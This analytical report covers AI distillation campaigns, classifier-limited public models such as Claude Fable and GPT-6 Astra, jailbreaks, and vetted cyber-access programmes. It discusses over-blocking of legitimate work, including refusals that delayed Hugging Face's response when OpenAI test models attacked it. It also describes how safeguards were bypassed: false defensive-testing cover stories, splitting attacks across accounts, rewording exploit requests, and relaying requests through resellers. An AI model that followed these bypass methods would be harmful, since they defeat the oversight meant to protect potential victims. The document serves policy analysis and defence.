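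Anthropic's defences limit how hidden reasoning can move between accounts, block requests that try to extract it, and close linked accounts, sometimes within two hours of the start of a campaign. Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block less than 0.1% of honest requests, which could still mean up to 1,000 mistakes per million. Since 24 September, it has charged customers for some blocked requests. It also says it has turned away significant revenue from distillers. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told a US Senate committee in April that AI companies have to manage a trade-off between preventing misuse and making their products easy to use (Toner, 2026).

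Even if a developer protected a model's reasoning perfectly, the ordinary answers would still be available, and Kaunismaa and colleagues needed only those. The developer cannot hide answers from customers who have paid for them, so it can only try to identify the customers who are collecting them for training.

### The campaigns from 2024 to 2026

Just Security traces the first signs of large-scale collection to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In February 2026 OpenAI warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to get around its defences, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

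Later that month Anthropic published an account of three campaigns against Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. It had high confidence in each attribution, based partly on technical data attached to the requests. Some of the data from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff.

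The companies mainly wanted Claude's skill in programming, using software tools and carrying out long tasks independently. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Anthropic doesn't report that any of the three companies asked for attack tools or weapons. Their requests looked harmless, and a single request could look like normal work until tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts.

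Resellers made the pattern of distillation requests harder to see. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls these resellers "transfer stations". It also describes aggregators, third-party services that pass requests to AI models and automatically obscure information about the user. Some campaigns automatically switched to another route when a developer blocked one.

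By the summer of 2026, some operators were trying to extract models' hidden reasoning directly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began in the first week of July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the company saw 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and later found related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether one actor was behind all the activity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how often the requests succeeded.

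The agencies' September advisory added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. It said the six had together taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

Some researchers have openly published their distillation work. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times in November 2026. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and using those to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but contain no instructions for companies to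 distil American models.

### How much the copying contributed

The number of exchanges shows how much a company collected, but not how much its model improved. To measure the improvement, someone would have to train the same model again without the copied answers and compare the two versions, which in practice only the company could do. Some of the requests may not have been for training. Anthropic reported that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, which suggests that Claude was answering some people who thought they were using Moonshot's model.

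In an advisory, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, nevertheless call distillation the core of these companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is good evidence that the companies valued the answers, but weak evidence of how much they gained. The timeline is also a reason for caution. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, though their list doesn't distinguish between versions.

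An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

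Chinese officials defended distillation when American officials raised it at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026. According to an American official familiar with the exchange, the Chinese side called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, but the agencies say the company trained it on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5. When Moonshot issued its denial, Brockman said it was too early to tell whether the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

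Wildeford and Bearman consider distillation a serious threat and argue for sanctions on the companies involved, but in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* they call the amount of ability transferred "unclear and disputed". They explain that adding another model's answers to a training programme is a hard research problem, because the new data can interact unpredictably with the old and the resulting model doesn't always improve. They also credit Chinese companies with advances of their own.

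Interconnects' *The distillation panic* objects to treating distillation as a peculiarly Chinese practice. Its author works on the Olmo models at the American research institute Ai2, which are distilled from a mixture of open and closed models. The newsletter adds that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models draw largely on Chinese open-weight models and that Elon Musk's company xAI has distilled from OpenAI. If most developers distil, distillation alone cannot explain why only some of them catch up.

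The closest known case to copying a dangerous capability is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). Anthropic says that Zhipu extracted cyber abilities from leading American models while developing it. The Tribune reports that a US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, able to build complete exploits. If Anthropic is right, copying contributed to a model that anyone can download and use to write attack software. The assessment doesn't separate any copied abilities from those Zhipu developed itself. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

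The dispute over Chinese companies is of limited use in deciding who should have access to a model. Those companies want a general model that can compete with Claude or GPT, and they collected millions of answers to build one. An adversary who wants one dangerous skill can start from an existing open-weight model and may need far fewer answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues used answers about roughly 5,000 harmless chemicals in most of their experiments, and on some tasks the student model stopped improving after only 500 examples. Even DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three that Anthropic described, collected about 30 times as many answers as a set of 5,000. Developers recognise distillation mostly by its volume and repetition, so such a small collection could easily pass for ordinary use.

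## Can a limited public version keep dangerous capabilities from its users?

A developer can sell a model widely and still keep most customers from using its most dangerous abilities. A limited public version probably stops beginners and slows down organised criminals, but it gives much weaker protection against a state. It also blocks legitimate work, sometimes a lot of it. In the two main cases of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the dangerous abilities remain in the model, and the developer relies on safeguards to keep customers from using them.

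### Ways to limit a model

The simplest method is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. But the ability stays in the weights, and a user who gives a convincing reason may still get help. More capable models aren't always better at refusing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than the less capable Claude Opus 5 to accept a user's unverifiable claim of authorisation.

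A classifier adds a second check that doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. Because it is a separate program, the developer can retrain it within weeks without changing the model. The dangerous capability is still in the model's weights, though, and the classifier can miss a harmful request that looks ordinary. It also lets through harmless answers, which someone can use to train another model.

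A developer can also have the classifier reroute a blocked request to a weaker model. An honest user then still gets an answer, but an attacker may also get whatever help the weaker model can give. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* gives results from ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting software flaws. On flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Mythos 5 scored 10.75, Opus 4.8 scored 5.56 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 4.44. By that measure, an attacker rerouted from the Mythos model to Opus 4.8 loses about half of the ability, but still has a slightly better tool than GPT-5.5 if Opus agrees to help.

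Developers could try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model itself. Google DeepMind's researchers found this technically difficult, but Anthropic has tried something similar with certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Anthropic limited how much Fable 5.2 improved at these skills during training. The model reportedly performs about as well as the smaller Opus 5.5 in those areas, with no loss of general programming ability. Doing the same for cyberattacks would be harder, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

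Finally, a developer can sell only a smaller model and withhold the stronger one. Customers then lose the stronger model's help with all work, including harmless work. The smaller model may soon need strict safeguards too. In an Anthropic test on 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%.

### One model under two names

Anthropic first judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for Mythos, the stronger model, and let only a handful of organisations use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Less than three months later, on 9 June 2026, the company released Fable 5 to the public.

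Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's system card for version 5.1 describes them as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Mythos has looser restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, and only customers Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it can offer Fable to everyone because of Fable's safeguards.

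At launch, Fable's classifiers looked for distillation attempts and for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier triggered, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. The company made the safeguards strict so that it could release the model quickly, and expected them to catch some harmless requests.

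Biology was the most heavily restricted subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic judged that the model could give a malicious user significant help not available elsewhere. It also found harmful and beneficial research hard to tell apart. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

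In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, and in the company's tests the new version rerouted about 85% fewer biology requests. Fable could now explain a blood test or help a doctor with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers therefore could not yet use Fable for their research.

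Fable reroutes blocked biology requests to Opus 5, which removes only part of the help a user could get. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card on an exercise in which teams, including specialists in viruses that infect bacteria, worked on research problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Opus 5 is older than Opus 5.5 and presumably saves less time, but an expert would probably still find it useful. The exercise is also somewhat reassuring, because no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

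### How Fable handles a request

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in response to US export controls. When it restored the model in July 2026, it published the categories its cybersecurity classifiers use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block all requests |
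| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
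| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks Fable to look for flaws in the shop's payment code. With Fable 5, the answer could depend on how hard the flaws were to find. Since version 5.1, Anthropic has allowed all users to search source code for flaws, so the classifier should let the request through, and Fable reports a serious flaw.

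The programmer then asks for an exploit to prove to a manager that the flaw is real. Writing exploits is in the high-risk category, so the classifier should block the request. The programmer sees a notice, and the request goes to Opus 4.8, which may or may not help. Rewording the request as an ordinary test script might get it past this first check, but the classifiers also examine what the model writes and could still stop the exploit.

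Anthropic can also review the exchange later. It keeps data from Fable and Mythos for 30 days to help it detect new kinds of attack and reduce mistaken blocks, according to iTnews. It looks for patterns across several requests, which matters when a user has split an attack into harmless-looking parts. Data retention is a drawback for customers in regulated industries, who could opt out of it with earlier models. Anthropic has since begun testing a system that monitors exchanges within the customer's own storage.

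If a criminal obtains the same payment code and makes the same two requests, the classifier receives the same text. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, and a classifier cannot reliably determine either from the text. Fable therefore finds the flaw for both users and refuses to write the exploit for both.

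The criminal could ask another model to write an exploit for the flaw. The open-weight model GLM-5.3, for instance, can build complete exploits. Anthropic accepts that attackers sometimes benefit from knowing about a flaw, but argues that defenders gain more because they learn what to fix. That argument is good when the person searching the code is also responsible for repairing it, but weaker for software that thousands of organisations use and many are slow to update.

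### Missed misuse and blocked work

A classifier can miss a harmful request or block a legitimate one. Making it stricter reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose, and says that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

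An example with invented numbers shows how many legitimate requests a wide margin can block. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others, so it misses 10 harmful requests and blocks about 5,000 legitimate ones. With a wide margin, it catches 99% and wrongly blocks 5%, so it misses one harmful request and blocks about 50,000 legitimate ones. The wider margin stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 45,000 more legitimate ones, or about 5,000 for each additional harmful request stopped.

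Harmful requests are so rare that even a fairly accurate classifier will mostly block people who meant no harm. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm being prevented. Wrongly blocking five thousand customers may be justified if it stops someone who is making progress on a biological weapon, but probably not if it stops someone who is trying to deface a website.

A better classifier can reduce this trade-off. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects account for nearly all blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. If the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, as Anthropic says, Fable 5.2 stops about as much misuse while interrupting users far less often.

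The 55% figure comes from Anthropic's own early testing in three of its products. Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, points out that it doesn't measure how likely Fable is to block a particular request. It also counts all blocks, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. Le Goff mentions an independent evaluation in which Fable 5.2 passed a request to Opus 4.8 even though the user wanted a plan to make an application more secure.

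### What the blocks cost

Some of Fable's early mistakes involved plainly harmless questions. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, reports that asking "What is protein?" sent a user to the weaker model in the week of the launch. Fable answered the question normally soon afterwards.

Other drawbacks are harder to notice. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports that users complained in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside group tested the model and found that its weights had not changed, but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. With version 5.1, Anthropic published results for Fable and Mythos side by side. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through a computer's command line, because the cybersecurity safeguards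 triggered on unrelated tasks.

Blocks can do the most damage when a defender needs help urgently. In July 2026, OpenAI models in testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but they refused, so it used an open-weight Chinese model instead. The refusals delayed the victim's response, while the attacking models were running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products.

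Those who favour wide release also worry about defenders who have no access. Chris Boehm, a technology chief at the security company Zero Networks, argued in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that a capability "barely moves the needle for the industry" when only 200 organisations have it. He said defenders could work as fast as attackers if everyone could use it on their own systems. This argument applies only to abilities that the public version keeps. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 let anyone search source code for flaws, which helps defenders a great deal, but a company needs another model or special permission to test its defences with a realistic attack.

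Anthropic gives more customers the benefit of the full model through Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. Any company with a Claude Enterprise subscription can use the product. Customers get the results of the scan but cannot direct Mythos freely, for example by simply asking it for an exploit.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also sold GPT-6 Astra with restrictions after rating it Critical for cybersecurity. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI launched the model on 3 September 2026 to customers in its Daybreak cybersecurity programme, with paying ChatGPT users and businesses to follow. The standard price was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5 at its launch. Only a small group of testers could use Astra's full cybersecurity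 abilities.

For everyone else, OpenAI relies on training the model to refuse, other protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop a task. Fried reports that when the safeguards flag an action, users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, may have to review it, while tasks run through the API stop. OpenAI warned that the safeguards could interrupt long tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity.

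Asking the user to review an action helps when the model has gone beyond what an honest user wanted. It does little against a user who wants an attack to succeed and will approve every step. OpenAI depends on refusals and its other protections against misuse to stop that user.

The refusals have improved but are far from complete. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and complied with the other 8.5%. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse the same request every time, and repeated attempts give OpenAI more chances to notice. Still, a high refusal rate is not enough without monitoring and bans, because people can keep trying.

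OpenAI says its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Those safeguards were off because the company was testing what the models could do. This result is mildly encouraging, but a hostile customer would try to bypass the safeguards, which did not happen in this incident. OpenAI also conceded that the limits on Astra would keep some government agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work to repair their systems.

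### Have the limits held?

People who test safeguards look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging requests so that a model gives help it should refuse. Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that was probably harmless but fell within the safety margin, the range of requests blocked as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

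Anthropic tested Fable 5 for more than 1,000 hours before releasing it, including through a programme that paid outsiders for finding weaknesses, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Yet Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that people got round the restriction on cyberattacks within days of the launch. Both claims can be true, because a jailbreak can work without being universal.

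Researchers at Amazon alarmed the US government when they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. By this account, the researchers had got past the safeguards but had not reached anything that only a Mythos-class model could do.

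Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also interrupted routine programming more often. The company said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

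The dispute over the Amazon finding was partly about how to measure a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers already have scores 0, regardless of what the model produced.

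Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds. But it means that a leak from Fable will count as less serious as open-weight models improve, even though the public will then have access to more dangerous tools. A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own product also has an interest in giving them low scores.

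Independent testing suggests that safeguards delay skilled people more often than they stop them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had examined. But between two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Seven hours of expert work would deter most amateurs, but an intelligence agency could easily manage it.

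The absence of a known universal jailbreak for Fable is only limited reassurance because, although researchers who find one have reasons to report it, an adversary has strong reasons to keep it secret. In its system card for version 5.1, Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, which is a weaker claim than that none exists.

Rerouting can also move the weak point to another model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of version 5.1 ran on the weaker model that handles requests when the safeguards trigger. An attacker gains less from a weaker model, but the developer still needs to protect it.

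### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known failure of safeguards against a state happened before Fable existed. A Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic called GTG-1002 in its November 2025 account, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The group told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Claude then looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

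Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, closed the accounts and notified organisations that the group had targeted. Claude's errors also slowed the attackers, because its output sometimes included passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret.

Monitoring ended the campaign on Claude, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets. Closing an account doesn't recover stolen data, and nothing prevented the group from continuing with another model. The group did have to reveal some of its methods and targets to an American company, which it could have avoided with a stolen copy of the model.

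Fable would be harder to use in the same way. Its classifiers should block exploit writing even when the user claims to be a defender, so the group's cover story would not be enough. Splitting the work into small pieces, as the group did, might still succeed, because many pieces would look like ordinary programming or low-risk security work. Anthropic's monitoring across requests is meant to catch this, but the group could spread its requests over many accounts, as the distillers did.

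### Which adversaries a limited version stops

A limited version works best against people who have little skill and need a lot of help. Beginners trying to make a biological weapon would face a classifier that blocks most biology research, and they would probably lack the skill to find a new jailbreak. They could copy one that someone else had published, but only until the developer fixed it. For such people, the safeguards may remove most of the extra help the stronger model would have given.

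The safeguards hinder a lone hacker less if he already knows how to write exploits. He can have Fable search source code, then write the exploit himself or use an open-weight model. Organised criminals can also pay people to look for jailbreaks. The safeguards make their work slower and more expensive, and may push them towards weaker tools, which is still a benefit when they are choosing among many possible targets.

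States have the time and experts to look for jailbreaks that nobody else knows about, and they may need the model to answer only a few prohibited questions. Anthropic has named state weapons programmes as a reason for its strict biology safeguards, since access to the model's raw abilities could speed up those programmes. The safeguards deny a state easy and unlimited use of those abilities, but the evidence gives little reason to expect them to completely block a determined intelligence agency.

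Because Fable and Mythos share the same weights, a state that copied them from a computer serving Fable would have the full model without Fable's classifiers. Anthropic also offers Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights may have to be stored in more places than if it served only a few hundred Mythos customers, and it has to protect them in every one. If Anthropic sold only a smaller model to the public, it could keep the stronger weights off the computers that serve the public.

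## Does it help to give the full model only to vetted users?

A classifier can't distinguish an online shop's programmer from a criminal who has stolen the shop's code, so an AI developer that wants to help only the programmer has to find out who is asking. Anthropic and OpenAI now check some customers' identity and purpose, and relax their models' safeguards for those who pass.

Vetting probably keeps out most amateurs and many criminals, and it lets defenders do work that the public versions block. It protects much less against a state, which can set up a real company or recruit an employee of an approved one.

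### What vetting adds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask a model for exploits and 50 of them are criminals. If all the requests look alike, the developer can only help everyone or refuse everyone. If it instead vets the applicants, and approves 90% of the honest ones but only 4% of the criminals, it serves 855 honest users and two criminals, and turns away 95 honest applicants. The criminals' share of the people it helps is then about 0.2%, compared with 5% if it helped everyone.

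Giving the full model only to vetted users helps only if criminals find the checks much harder to pass than honest people do. An adversary who can pass them easily is better off than before, because approved users get help that the public version refuses.

A developer can record the result of vetting a user as a credential on the user's account. When a request arrives, a classifier identifies the type of task, such as analysing malware or writing an exploit, and the system checks whether the account has permission for it. The classifier no longer has to infer a stranger's motives from the request, but it still has to identify the task correctly, and a user with the right credential can still lie about who owns the target.

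A strategy called differential access goes further than screening. Its aim is to give defenders an advantage over attackers, so a developer also has to help defenders get the model and use it well. There are three approaches, for increasingly dangerous capabilities:

- **Promote access.** The developer offers the capability widely, perhaps even as an open-weight model, and may encourage defenders to adopt it with early access or money.
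- **Manage access.** The developer verifies users and controls which abilities each of them can use.
- **Deny by default.** Only a few carefully chosen defenders get the capability, perhaps under supervision. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments have it.

The choice also depends on how well a defender can protect its access to the model and how much other people rely on that defender. A major software company may have both strong security and many people who rely on it. A small hospital's patients rely on it heavily, but it may not be able to secure an account with access to the full model. The developer could instead have a few trusted experts use the model to test the hospital's systems.

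The argument for favouring defenders is that attackers may get similar abilities anyway, by using open-weight models, stealing models or building their own. If developers refuse all risky requests, defenders who respect those refusals will face these attackers without comparable tools.

### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic began with a policy close to denying access by default. On 7 April, it announced access to Claude Mythos Preview for 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

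In June, Anthropic added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) also cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it planned to offer Mythos-class abilities to many more organisations for specific defensive tasks.

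The route for those organisations was the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes the early version as a free programme for professionals whose legitimate work set off the safeguards on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. That version had a single level of access. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that Mythos-class access would follow.

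On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets them out as follows:

- **Defense Access** covers responding to attacks, analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply, including bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws.
- **Red Team Access** adds exploit development and authorised attacks on an organisation's systems. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each.
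- **Specialized Access** is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move to this tier.

The programmer at the online shop would probably need only Defense Access to confirm the flaw in the payment code, but Red Team Access to develop a full attack on it.

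Even the highest tier keeps some safeguards. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in all three tiers, and the programme leaves the biology safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers who need the model's biological abilities. A wrong approval there could do more lasting harm, because nobody can fix people's vulnerability to a new pathogen the way software makers can fix a flaw after an attack.

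Price has become less of an obstacle as the programme has grown. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their credits ran out. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, about a third as much, so vetting is now the main barrier to access.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI was preparing a similar scheme by December 2025, when it warned that coming models might reach its High level for cybersecurity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. In June 2026, OpenAI began letting approved security companies use GPT-5.5 in products and services for their own customers through the scheme, by then called Trusted Access for Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

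In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then part of its Daybreak cybersecurity products, into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Blue to most defenders, for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking fixes. Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained specially for cybersecurity. The first such model under the new tiers was GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI designed to complete requests that its standard models may refuse, including requests to develop exploits.

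GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI first offered it to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to include all of them within weeks. At the end of November, OpenAI still required separate approval to use it. OpenAI says the model does better than GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse, so customers with access can do more than they could with Astra.

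Anthropic and OpenAI give vetted users different levels of access. Anthropic lets Defense Access customers use Mythos, its strongest model for cybersecurity, for a limited range of work. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer also has Daybreak Red. An independent researcher can therefore get Mythos with looser restrictions but cannot currently apply for similar access to Astra, because Daybreak Red is open only to businesses.

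Both companies also require further steps after approval. An administrator at the approved organization usually has to switch on access for particular teams or projects. In Codex, the user then has to turn on Daybreak before making a request. These steps keep the reduced safeguards away from employees who don't need them, which gives an adversary fewer people to target.

### The terms compared

The main terms around the beginning of December 2026 were these:

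| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who qualifies | Defense: organisations and individuals. Red Team and Specialized: organisations only | Blue: organisations, governments and adult individuals. Red: approved businesses only |
| What it unlocks | Defense: defensive work. Red Team: exploits and authorised attacks. Specialized: authorised attacks on critical systems | Blue: fewer refusals on some models. Red: fewer refusals on more models, including Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber: separate approval |
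| Identity checks | Photo identification and possibly a live selfie; organisations also give their registration details. Red Team applicants provide evidence of their security work | Checks on identity and trustworthiness, with questions about the applicant's work. Extra identity requirements for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Login and network rules | Defense: a second login step and short-lived keys, with stricter rules from 15 December. Higher tiers: phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic | Individuals: a physical security key. GPT-6 Cyber through the API: approved network addresses only |
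| Data retention | Required, with exemptions for some customers; 30 days by default for Mythos | Approval doesn't include an exemption from retention, which customers must arrange separately |

OpenAI announced that the physical key requirement would apply to individuals from 1 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. Anthropic's programme depends partly on applicants' honesty about security. For example, an organisation applying for either of the higher tiers attests that it controls the devices its staff use and runs background checks. Anthropic enforces some other rules itself. For instance, a team's workspace on its developer platform stays inactive until the workspace's settings meet the requirements.

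### Every customer is a possible way in

About 200 organisations had joined Project Glasswing by June. If each filled its 25 places under Specialized Access, about 5,000 people would have the loosest version of the model. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, whether by mistake or on purpose, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one breach in a year is then

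1 − 0.9999^5,000 ≈ 39%.

If 1,000 organisations each filled all 75 of their Red Team Access places, the chance of at least one breach would be more than 99.9%. A developer that expands its programme should therefore expect some breaches and plan to detect them quickly.

The outsider in such a breach would have an account but not the weights, so the developer could still cut off access. But the model's first few answers might be enough to do harm, especially if the account is allowed to use the model to write exploits.

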